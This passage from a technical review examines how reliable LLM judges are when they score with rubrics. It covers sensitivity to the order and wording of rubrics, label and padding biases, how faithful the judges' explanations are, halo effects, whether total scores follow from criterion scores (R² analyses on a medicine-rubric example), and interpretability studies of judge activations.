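Most of the changes were small. When the levels ran from 5 to 1, GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.29 points on average, or about 1.2 points for each score that changed. Some of these scores would probably have changed even with the same prompt. Li and colleagues don't report how often that happens, but Kim and colleagues measured it on the same benchmark for two related models, and found that GPT-4o mini changed 5.8% of its scores and GPT-5.4 changed 10.8%. If GPT-4o is similar, noise explains some of the score changes in its column but not all of them.

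Altering the rubric hardly changed agreement with human raters. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the standard rubric and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the altered ones, even though about a fifth of the individual scores changed.

Order matters partly because some judges favour a particular place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave judges each text ten times, with the five levels arranged so that every score appeared in every place twice. A judge that always picks the score whose description fits will therefore choose each place 20% of the time, whatever that score is. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, choosing the first place 27.8% of the time and the last place 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral, at 20.3%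 and 21.1%.

Xu and colleagues also found that scores shifted with the order of the criteria in a prompt. Reordering only the score levels changed which response scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. The top responses were probably close in many of these cases, but the choice still matters if a developer keeps only the highest-scoring one or trains a model on it.

Rewording a criterion can have similar effects. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in four ways each. The affirmative and negated versions had the same meaning, as did the version with an "if" condition and the one with an exception. When a judge gives different verdicts under two equivalent versions, at least one verdict must be wrong, so the test needs no human labels.

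Six inexpensive models changed an average of 11% to 15% of their verdicts between equivalent versions. On short test conversations with Korean rubrics, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. With English rubrics, the rates for these two models were 5.6% and 9.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran separately with reasoning on, changed 0% to 3.5% of its verdicts, depending on the language and the pair of versions. Claude drafted the criteria and the test conversations, which may have given the Claude judges an advantage.

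Rewording can also cause errors that ordinary validation misses, which lowered accuracy by up to 27.9% in *When Rubrics Backfire*. These errors ran in a consistent direction, and a model trained on such a judge's labels picks up the same bias. Random errors would be less harmful because they partly cancel out over many examples.

### Whether explanations give the real reasons

An explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that produced the verdict. The label experiments suggest that many explanations are not faithful, but the prompt made this likely by asking for the choice first and a brief reason second. A model writes its output in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it.

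Tapwal and colleagues compared this arrangement with two alternatives. Their judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used pairs of summaries that the same LLM had written as paraphrases of each other. Neither summary in a pair should win, and two people who checked a sample of 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges followed one of three protocols:

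- **Direct verdict:** choose the better summary and explain briefly.
- **Named criteria:** consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then choose and explain.
- **Evidence first:** write notes with quotations for each criterion, score the summaries from those notes alone, then derive the verdict from the scores.

The judge compared two summaries, one labeled as coming from an LLM and the other from an older program that extracts sentences from the document. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B on 1,000 pairs as ties, wins for summary 1 and wins for summary 2.

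| Protocol | No labels | Summary 1 labelled "LLM" | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0 / 540 / 460 | 0 / 1,000 / 0 | 0 / 800 / 200 |
| Named criteria | 840 / 97 / 63 | 215 / 680 / 105 | 210 / 683 / 107 |
| Evidence first | 937 / 34 / 29 | 925 / 39 / 36 | 923 / 39 / 38 |

Adding labels clearly disrupted the direct and named-criteria protocols, and the presence of the labels affected the verdicts more than their content did. Summary 1 kept winning after the labels were swapped, and the other four judges showed the same pattern. If the judge had simply preferred whichever summary had the "LLM" label, the swap would have moved its choices to summary 2.

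The labels barely affected the evidence-first protocol's verdicts. It rated nearly every pair a tie, which was correct for these summaries but doesn't show that it would detect a real difference in quality.

To study explanations separately from verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues selected cases where the labels had not changed the verdict. They scored an explanation as 1 if its wording was closer to a description of the label's favoured side and 0 if it was closer to the opposite description. Mistral 7B averaged about 0.43, Llama 3.1 8B between 0.25 and 0.35, and the other three models no more than about 0.10. They treat the higher scores as signs that explanations bend towards the label, but an average below 0.5 means that more explanations leaned away from the favoured side than towards it. They also give no scores for explanations written without labels, which would provide a comparison.

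The results on style are more convincing. Padding one summary with redundant text moved verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the direct protocol, 9 to 14 under named criteria and at most 2 under evidence first. Conciseness was one of the named criteria, so padding should have counted against the summary. Instead, between 48% and 70% of explanations under the named-criteria protocol used language that matched the padding, such as praising the extra words as detail. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects. These results come from single runs of small models and have no confidence intervals, but they suggest that naming criteria in a prompt can give a judge more ways to justify a preference without making it check the criteria.

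Reading the explanations won't reliably expose such errors. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, asked people to work out a judge's verdict from its explanation alone. When the verdict was wrong, people could recover it from 87% of the explanations, and only 2% pointed to the correct verdict. A reader who didn't check the original text would therefore usually find a coherent case for the wrong answer.

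Occasionally a judge explains a case correctly but gives the wrong verdict. The negated Korean version of one of Han and Kim's criteria required that the counsellor not finish the final turn without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarized, but it applied the rule backwards and marked the criterion as violated. It gave the correct verdict under the affirmative version of the same criterion.

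### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge might also report its reasons accurately but have different reasons from an expert's. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 mini whether chatbot replies to medical questions left out important information. It then compared the omissions the models named with those that clinicians had identified.

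In 8,725 cases, the judge and the clinicians' assessment both rated a reply incomplete. The judge identified the same main omission as the clinicians' assessment in 24.6% of these cases, a partly overlapping one in 45.2% and an entirely different one in 30.2%. For a reply about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician listed a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions, such as preeclampsia, that make exercise unsafe.

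Both of those omissions could be real, and the study doesn't report how often two clinicians would name the same one. The judges were also poor at the task. In the fair comparisons, the best judge had a 66% chance of scoring a complete reply above an incomplete one, compared with 50% for guessing. Many agreements must therefore have been coincidences, so one would expect the reasons to differ. GPT-5 mini, one of the three judges, also classified whether the reasons matched, which adds some uncertainty to the percentages.

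The study therefore doesn't show that the judges misreported their reasons. But people use those reasons, and a developer who revised replies to fix the omissions a judge named would often leave the clinician's concern unaddressed, even where the judge and the clinician had agreed that the reply was incomplete.

### When a bias amounts to cue-matching

A judge can assess the content properly and still let an irrelevant label tip a close decision. The label's influence therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge is matching cues instead of applying its criteria.

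Suppose a judge compares two responses and estimates that the first is better by m, where a negative m means that the second is better. A favourable label adds b to whichever response carries it. The judge chooses the first response if m + b > 0 when that response has the label, and if m − b > 0 when the other one does. Apart from exact ties, swapping the label changes the verdict only when

|m| < b

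The verdict shift rate therefore depends on both the strength of the bias and how close the pairs are. If m is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a bias of 0.1 changes 10% of verdicts. If every pair is nearly tied, with m between −0.1 and 0.1, the same bias changes every verdict.

The direct verdicts in the study by Tapwal and colleagues don't establish a strong preference, because nearly all of the pairs were ties and even a tiny preference could have decided all 1,000. The changes that Li and colleagues found in GPT-4o's scores also look mostly like borderline decisions, because a score that moved usually went to the next level.

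The largest label effects are harder to explain this way. The story pairs in *The Judge Who Never Admits* were supposed to differ in literary quality, yet the education label changed at least 74% of Qwen3-235B's choices. On this model, the label outweighed the perceived difference in quality in about three-quarters of the pairs, which is close to pure cue-matching. GPT-4o's shifts of 8 to 16 points on the same stories are compatible with relying mainly on the text and using the label to settle close calls.

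If biases mostly affect close calls, they should also be weaker for criteria that a judge can check against something definite. Kim and colleagues found some support for this when they reversed the score scale. For six of seven judges, the reversal had the least effect on ratings of whether a summary's claims followed from the source article, and the most on ratings of coherence or relevance. For the seventh, GPT-5.4, it had the most effect on the ratings of claims. On BiGGen Bench, safety ratings were among the most affected even though the safety criteria are fairly explicit, so checkability explains at most part of the pattern.

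For the medicine rubric, this suggests that a label such as "expert" is more likely to affect the points for plain language than those for the dose. It is usually easy to tell whether a reply gives the maximum as 4 grams, but whether its language is plain is often a close call. A judge could therefore apply the dose criterion correctly and still give the reply a biased total score.

### Length and family preference under a rubric

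Lin's study of Taiwanese exam questions found no sign that the LLM judges preferred longer answers or answers by models from their own family, two biases that researchers have often reported. The two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had also written the answers, which allowed Lin to check for both biases.

Among answers to the same question, the typical correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. An answer that covers more of the rubric's criteria is usually longer and also deserves more marks, so this correlation would appear even if the judges had no preference for length.

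Comparing the two models as writers gives a better test of whether length affects scores. Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, yet their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Luna's scores rose from 0.790 at low reasoning effort to 0.934 at high effort, with hardly any change in length. At high effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet 5's, which averaged 538.

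The judges also showed little sign of favoring their own model family. The Luna judges scored Luna's answers 0.012 of full marks lower than Sonnet 5's, and the Sonnet 5 judges' averages for the two families differed by only 0.003. Lin notes that the study can't rule out such a preference in general because it included only one model from each family.

The length result has a similar weakness. If Sonnet 5's longer answers were slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have hidden the difference, and there were no human marks to check this against. Padding the same answer with redundant text, as Tapwal and colleagues did with summaries, would test this more directly.

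Lin's judges had an official answer or explicit criteria for most of the 24 questions, which may have limited the effect of length and style on their scores. But those judges were also newer and more capable than the ones in the label and padding experiments, which may explain the difference instead. Giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the same labelled or padded answers with and without the exam rubrics would distinguish between the two explanations.

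## Whether the total score follows from the criterion scores

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still give the wrong total. Under the medicine rubric, for example, the fluent reply with the wrong dose earns 5 points before the cap and 3 after it. A judge that writes 5 has added the points without applying the cap. One that writes 8 must have based the total on something other than the criterion scores.

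A total follows from the criterion scores if the judge forms each score separately and then combines them by the rubric's aggregation rule. Researchers call this composition. If a formula combines separate verdicts, as in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), the total necessarily follows from them. Many judges instead write the criterion scores and the total in a single output, so the total may not depend on the scores.

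The main alternative is the halo pattern, which psychologists first described in human raters. An overall impression comes first, and the criterion scores follow from it. For example, a judge might mark a drug dose as correct because the reply seems good in general. The total then agrees with the criterion scores, but only because both reflect the same impression. Having the judge list the criterion scores before the total doesn't prevent this, because the judge has already read the whole reply when it writes the first score.

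### Weights that the rubric didn't give

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that judges reweight criteria. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each chatbot's reply with a baseline reply. They asked the judge for a preference on each of five criteria and an overall preference, without specifying how to weight the criteria. Across four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

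These correlations don't show how much weight a judge gives each criterion. If models with good style also tend to be complete and correct, all three criteria will correlate with the overall score whichever one the judge uses. The rank correlation for style was exactly 1 for every judge, which suggests that the correlations were calculated from the benchmark scores of a small set of models, not from the scores of individual replies.

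Feuer and colleagues got more direct evidence by altering all of the top model's replies in one way at a time and having GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each reply lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the replies as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The edits differ in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and a wrong fact may affect only one. Extreme compression also makes a reply less complete. Still, a judge that gave much weight to correctness should have taken off more than 13% for a major error in every reply.

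The rubric had no rule for combining the criterion scores, so none of this broke a stated rule. The judges had to weight the criteria somehow, and their weights probably weren't the ones most developers would want.

### Predicting the total from the criterion scores

The same research group's later measure, schematic adherence, starts with a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict a judge's overall score from its k criterion scores:

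overall score = β₀ + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + βₖcₖ + error

Here c₁ to cₖ are the criterion scores and the β values are the estimated weights. The fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

An R² of 1 means the formula reproduces every overall score, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average. A second, polynomial regression adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair, so it can capture cases where one criterion matters more when another fails. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

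Feuer and colleagues applied the measure to Arena-Hard-Auto in 2025, with the same five criteria.

| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

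They interpret the low R² values as judges deviating from their own rubric. But they also told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count for each task. A judge that did this would weight the criteria differently from question to question, so no single formula could fit its total scores. For example, if it decided half the questions on correctness alone and the other half on style alone, and the two scores were unrelated, R² would be only 0.5 even though the judge had followed its instructions.

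Unreadable output may also have lowered R², but it can't explain a value near 0.1. The software recorded a tie when it couldn't extract a score, which happened in 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments in the two main settings. If failed extraction had replaced all the criterion scores with ties in 15% of judgments and left the overall verdicts intact, a judge that otherwise used a fixed formula would still have an R² of about 0.85. So DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts probably had little to do with its criterion scores, at least with reasoning turned off.

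The 2025 study also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges barely distinguished the criteria. This seems to conflict with the low R² values. If the criterion scores of individual replies were that similar, the choice of weights would hardly matter, and R² would be above 0.9 even if the weights changed from question to question. The likely explanation is that the correlations compare how the criteria rank whole models, after averaging over hundreds of questions, while the R² values describe single verdicts. Averaging cancels much of the noise, and for the benchmark's final rankings the linear R² was 0.998.

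### Why another study found a close fit

In *What makes the whole?*, Savita Bhat and Vasudeva Varma tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogue and essays. Even their lowest R², 0.755, was slightly higher than GPT-4o mini's on Arena-Hard-Auto.

Both sets of results can be right, because R² depends heavily on the prompt's instructions. In Bhat and Varma's analysis, the structure the task imposed on the scores explained 38.4% of the variation in how judges combined criteria, and the choice of model explained 2.2%. R² should be lower when the prompt encourages judges to set new weights for every question, and higher when it fixes how the criterion scores relate to the total. This explanation is plausible, but no one seems to have tested it by running the same judges under both studies' prompts.

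A high R² also doesn't show which criteria influence the judge most. Bhat and Varma ranked the criteria by their importance to the overall score, once for the judges and once for people. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The values ranged from −0.07 to 0.20, so the judges' rankings bore little or no relation to people's.

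Some of that mismatch may come from the method, because regression can't estimate weights reliably when criterion scores nearly duplicate one another. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) shows how serious this can be. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models scored university students' work on three criteria, and the correlations between criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. The standard measure of such overlap is the variance inflation factor:

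VIF = 1 / (1 − R²ⱼ)

where R²ⱼ is the share of variance in criterion j's scores that the other criteria predict. Values above 5 are usually a warning sign. For Qwen's scores on coverage and accuracy, the factor was 44.6, which means that the other two criteria predicted about 98% of the variance. When the researchers used DeepSeek's three scores to predict instructors' grades, terminology and clarity even received a negative weight, although students who scored higher on it tended to get better grades.

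Bhat and Varma's experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on estimated weights. They damaged one quality of a text at a time and found that a close fit doesn't guarantee sensitivity.

### R² on the medicine rubric

A small example shows that R² can even rank judges in the wrong order. The medicine rubric has three binary criteria, so there are eight patterns of passes and failures. The example assumes that all eight patterns are equally common and that the judge marks every criterion correctly. The last column gives the linear formula's best predictions of the correct totals.

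| Dose (5) | Warning (3) | Plain language (2) | Plain sum | Correct total | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| no | yes | no | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| no | yes | yes | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| yes | no | no | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| yes | no | yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| yes | yes | no | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| yes | yes | yes | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The cap changes only one total, in the fourth row. A judge that ignores the cap gives the plain sums, which a linear formula reproduces exactly, so its R² is 1. For a judge that applies the cap, the squared errors of the predictions add up to 2, and the squared differences between the correct totals and their average of 4.75 add up to 79.5:

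R² = 1 − 2 / 79.5 = 0.975

The judge that breaks the rule therefore gets a higher R² than the judge that follows it. The polynomial version narrows the gap by raising the rule-follower's R² to 0.994, but the rule-breaker's is still higher. With a harsher rule that sets the total to zero whenever the dose is wrong, the linear R² falls to 0.948, although the polynomial fits exactly.

The estimated weights are misleading too. For the judge that applies the cap, they are 5.5, 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 5, 3 and 2. An analyst might conclude that the judge reweighted the criteria in favour of the dose, even though it followed the rubric exactly.

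R² measures whether some consistent formula connects the scores, not necessarily the rubric's formula. A judge that swapped the weights of dose and plain language and ignored the cap would also get an R² of 1, even though its total would be right for only four of the eight patterns. A more informative test is to calculate the correct total from the judge's criterion scores and count how often the judge's own total matches it. The judge that applies the cap matches on all eight patterns, and the one that ignores it matches on seven.

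This matters more when people use R² to correct scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) treats √(1 − R²) as a measure of a judge's bias, then compresses the judge's scores and adds random noise to limit the effect of that bias. By this measure, even with the polynomial fit, the judge that applies the medicine rubric's cap would have a bias of 0.08 and the judge that ignores it would have none.

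### How halo produces a good fit

A judge that never checks the criteria can also score close to 1. In the extreme case, it marks all three criteria as met and gives 10 points to every reply it judges good overall, and marks none as met and gives 0 to the rest, so the criterion scores predict the total perfectly.

The same happens with less extreme scores. Suppose the total is the judge's overall impression, which has a variance of 1, and each of k criterion scores is that impression plus a small independent error with variance v. Then

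correlation between any two criteria = 1 / (1 + v)

R² = k / (k + v)

With three criteria and v = 0.1, the correlation is 0.91 and R² is 0.968, almost the same as for the judge that applied the cap correctly. Adding criteria raises R² further, because the errors average out.

Correlated criterion scores don't prove halo. Students who cover more of a topic often reason better about it, so an accurate judge's scores would also be correlated. To test for halo, researchers need to alter one aspect of a text and see which scores change, or estimate how much correlation real differences in quality would produce.

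Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, took the first approach with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained for judging. They damaged 1,000 texts, such as summaries, in 18 ways, each intended to affect a particular quality, and human annotators checked a sample. The judges scored one criterion at a time from 1 to 5. The table shows how much three kinds of damage lowered GPT-3.5's average scores.

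| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Spelling mistakes mostly affected scores on the right criteria, but a wrong fact lowered the grammar score by nearly 3 points although the grammar was fine. Putting sentences in the wrong order should have lowered the coherence score, but GPT-3.5's score hardly changed. GPT-4's scores responded more to errors relevant to the criterion, but also more to irrelevant ones. Explicit instructions to use only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The pattern persisted even when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, so the judges were probably applying a general standard of their own in addition to whatever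 the prompt specified.

Newer judges still show halo, though apparently in a milder form. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli then measured how strongly the prediction errors were correlated between competencies. If a judge is unusually favorable to an essay as a whole, for instance, all five of its scores will be higher than predicted.

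This residual correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. It was 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The values depend strongly on the essays and the statistical model, so they are better for comparing judges within the study than for measuring the absolute amount of halo. On two sets of English essays, no judge had more halo than whichever of two trained human raters had more.

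Separate prompts for each criterion reduce the problem. In a small follow-up on 125 essays, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each competency in its own call. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with reductions for five of the six models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also made separate judgments its default to avoid halo. But the same general impression can still influence every score when the prompts are separate, and the judges in Hu and colleagues' experiments confused criteria even though they scored them one at a time. Scores alone can't show whether a model has separate internal features for each criterion.

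The exam's total is the sum of the five competency scores, so R² would be 1 for every judge, whatever its level of halo. Sunkavalli also asked 11 of the judges for a single mark out of 1,000 on 125 of the same essays. The judges' average marks shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores compared with their totals from the five-part rubric, and the largest shift was about 140 points. Judges asked only for a total therefore don't reliably give the sum of the scores they would have given the parts, although the two rubrics' wording may account for some of the difference.

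### Giving the judge the criterion scores

The cleanest test of the final step is to give the judge correct criterion scores and ask it only to combine them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) does this with a benchmark called TradeoffBench. For each of five criteria, the prompt states whether response A is better, response B is better or they are equal. Under the prompt's explicit aggregation rule, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on at least one criterion, the judge must answer that the rubric doesn't determine a winner. The prompt bans weights, priorities and majority voting.

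Six open models with reasoning turned off were right on all 2,855 pairs in which one response clearly won or the two were equal, but they often broke the rule on the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted.

| Judge | Picked a winner despite the conflict | Picked the same winner with A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
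| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0.0% |

Many of these choices depended on which response came first. GLM-4-9B chose the same position in both orders for 766 pairs, so position explains most of its high error rate. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same winner in both orders, the winner was always the response that was better on more criteria, so the models had fallen back on the majority rule that the prompt banned. The models had no response text to read, so fluency and tone can't have caused these errors.

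Reasoning almost eliminated violations of the rule for combining scores. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned on, using every combination of criterion scores. The models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicting criteria and got all the other cases right. With reasoning off, the judges had to combine five scores and answer immediately, without any explanation. They may have failed because they couldn't work through the rule first, rather than because they followed a different one.

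The task is harder when the judge has to score the criteria as well. On 200 conflicting pairs of actual responses, each shown in both orders, Qwen3-8B wrongly named a winner 84 times out of 400 with reasoning on, and Qwen3.8-27B did so 31 times. GPT-6.1 Sol made no such errors. When the prompt no longer stated how to handle conflicts, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those it ranked one criterion above another without giving a reason.

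These responses answered simple tasks such as arithmetic, and software could check the criteria. The last test used ordinary chatbot replies and the criteria of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For 23 pairs, four human raters agreed exactly on which reply was better on each criterion, but different criteria favored different replies, so the rule allowed no winner. GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and three Qwen models did so in more than half of theirs.

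In all of these cases, the winner followed from the judge's own criterion scores. The judges had applied the rule, but their scores did not show the conflict between criteria that the human raters saw. The judges may have disagreed with the raters about a criterion. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, because a judge that favours one reply overall and scores every criterion in its favour has no conflict to resolve. Software that calculated the winners from those criterion scores would have given the same results.

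## What happens inside the model when it scores

Experiments on an LLM judge's verdicts change the prompt and record the score. With an open model, researchers can also examine the computation that produces the score. This may show whether the score depends on the rubric or on something else that happens to agree with the rubric.

Examining the model's internal computation could help where scores alone are ambiguous. For example, when a judge's scores on different criteria are correlated, one overall impression may have influenced them all (a halo effect), or the judge may have assessed each criterion separately. The internal computation should differ between these two cases.

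### Methods for looking inside

A language model processes its prompt in layers, 32 in the smaller judges below and about 60 in the larger ones. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Attention updates them with information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token on its own. The model computes its rating from the activations of the last token in the prompt, so anything that affects the rating has to reach that token.

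Studies of judges use four main methods:

- A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts something, such as an expert's rating, from the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one meaning.
- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of the rating the model would produce if it stopped there.
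- Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes.

Probes, autoencoders and the logit lens only read the activations, so they can show that information is present but not that the judge uses it. Patching changes the computation and can therefore show cause and effect. A common measure for a pair of texts, one clean and one damaged, is

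effect = (patched − damaged) / (clean − damaged)

where each term is the judge's output, such as its expected rating. Suppose a judge gives a summary 4.2 and a version with a wrong name 3.2. If copying the clean run's activations at one point into the damaged run raises the rating from 3.2 to 3.9, the effect is 0.7, so much of the difference passes through that point.

### How an error in a summary reaches the rating

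In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced this path in two open models trained as judges, Themis (built on Llama 3 8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral 7B). They used GPT-4o to make damaged copies of news summaries, each with exactly one error. Four kinds of error, such as a misspelling or a wrong tense, affected readability. The other four, such as a swapped name, a changed number or a reversed meaning, affected accuracy.

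In both judges, the error first affected the MLPs of the earliest layers, at the altered word. Attention then related the word to its context. The effect of a wrong preposition spread over the next two or three tokens, while the effect of a swapped name or number stayed on the altered word. Around layers 13 to 15, attention carried the result to the last token of the prompt, and above layer 15 the MLPs turned it into a rating.

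The logit lens showed the rating forming late and quite suddenly. In Themis, the digits 1 to 5 had almost no probability until about layer 22, and their probability rose most steeply at layer 26, compared with layer 25 in Prometheus. These layers were the same for all eight kinds of error and for a second set of much shorter summaries.

Vasava and Jiang also traced Llama 3 8B before it was trained as a judge. It moved information to the last token much as Themis does, but its rating formed at layer 28. Its MLPs below layer 15 had more influence at the last token, with an average effect of 0.056, compared with 0.010 in Themis. Training as a judge seems to have refined a process the general model already had.

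These findings cover only cases where the judge responded to the error. The researchers dropped every pair whose expected rating changed by less than 0.05 points, because the effect formula divides by that difference. About 25% to 40% of the readability pairs and 50% to 70% of the accuracy pairs passed this filter. What happens inside a judge when it misses a misspelling or a wrong name remains unknown, although those failures matter most to anyone relying on its scores.

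Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judges follow a structured procedure rather than an ad hoc shortcut. The path from the damaged words to the last token is weak evidence for this on its own. The two summaries in a pair differ only in the damaged words, so any change in the rating must start there and reach the last token, even in a judge that matches surface cues such as misspellings.

Swapped names are more informative, because a summary that credits the wrong footballer reads as well as the correct one. The judge must therefore use the article somehow to detect the error. Vasava and Jiang infer that attention retrieves the matching facts from the article, but they patched only a few tokens around the error and the last token of the prompt, not any tokens in the article.

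Themis also treated some errors as more serious than others, settling on a 2 for swapped names and reversed meanings but a 4 for wrong tenses. These differences are sensible, but the study used one fixed prompt for each judge, so it can't show whether they came from the written criterion or from training.

### Activations that match experts better than the score does

A judge's activations may also contain information that its printed rating leaves out. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters. The two judges scored 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each criterion. Three experts had already rated the same summaries.

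The researchers recorded the activations of the last token at layer 53, near the end of both models, and used sparse autoencoders to split them into features. For each criterion, they selected the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated highly, or on those rated poorly. For Gemma 3, this left 42 to 87 of 16,384 features per criterion. For Qwen 3.5, it left 44 to 75. When the researchers shuffled the expert ratings, no more than about 6 features per criterion were selected on average.

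Each criterion had its own set of features, with some overlap. When Haldar and colleagues selected features for the same criterion from two halves of the data, the two sets shared 86% of their features for Gemma 3 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. Sets for two different criteria shared 62% and 40%, respectively. The researchers take this as evidence that the judges represent the criteria separately.

The sets could also differ because the researchers selected features using the experts' ratings, which varied by criterion. Even if a judge's activations were identical under all four prompts, the features associated with coherent summaries would differ from those associated with fluent ones. Using the same set of expert ratings throughout and changing only the criterion in the prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

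Haldar and colleagues then trained probes on the selected features to predict the experts' ratings. The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 summaries not used in training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3's score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5's score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
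| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes did better in seven of eight cases, although the two differences for relevance are small enough to be due to chance. A probe that used only 13 surface statistics of the summaries, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached at most 0.138. The activations therefore contain information about quality that simple surface features don't capture.

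Most of the gap for fluency arises because the judges scored more harshly than the experts, not because they detected which summaries were fluent and reported the opposite. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and the judges usually scored lower, which made Krippendorff's alpha negative. The judges still tended to score more fluent summaries higher, with modest positive rank correlations of 0.251 for Gemma 3 and 0.299 for Qwen 3.5.

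The probes had an advantage because they learned the experts' scale from 1,280 rated summaries, while the judges had no examples. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained another model on the same ratings, using only the probabilities the judge gave to the digits 1 to 5. This raised agreement on fluency to 0.380 for Gemma 3 and 0.392 for Qwen 3.5, closing about four-fifths of the gap for Gemma 3 and seven-tenths for Qwen 3.5. The probes' remaining advantage of about 0.2 for each judge is better evidence that the score loses information.

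The judges' harshness may even come from following the rubric. Under the fluency criterion, sentences should have no formatting problems or capitalization errors, but the summaries were entirely in lowercase. The experts had the same definition and mostly gave a 5 anyway. A judge that deducts points for missing capitals applies the criterion more literally than the experts did, and a probe trained to match the experts would learn to undo those deductions. Haldar and colleagues mention the lowercase text as a possible cause but don't test it.

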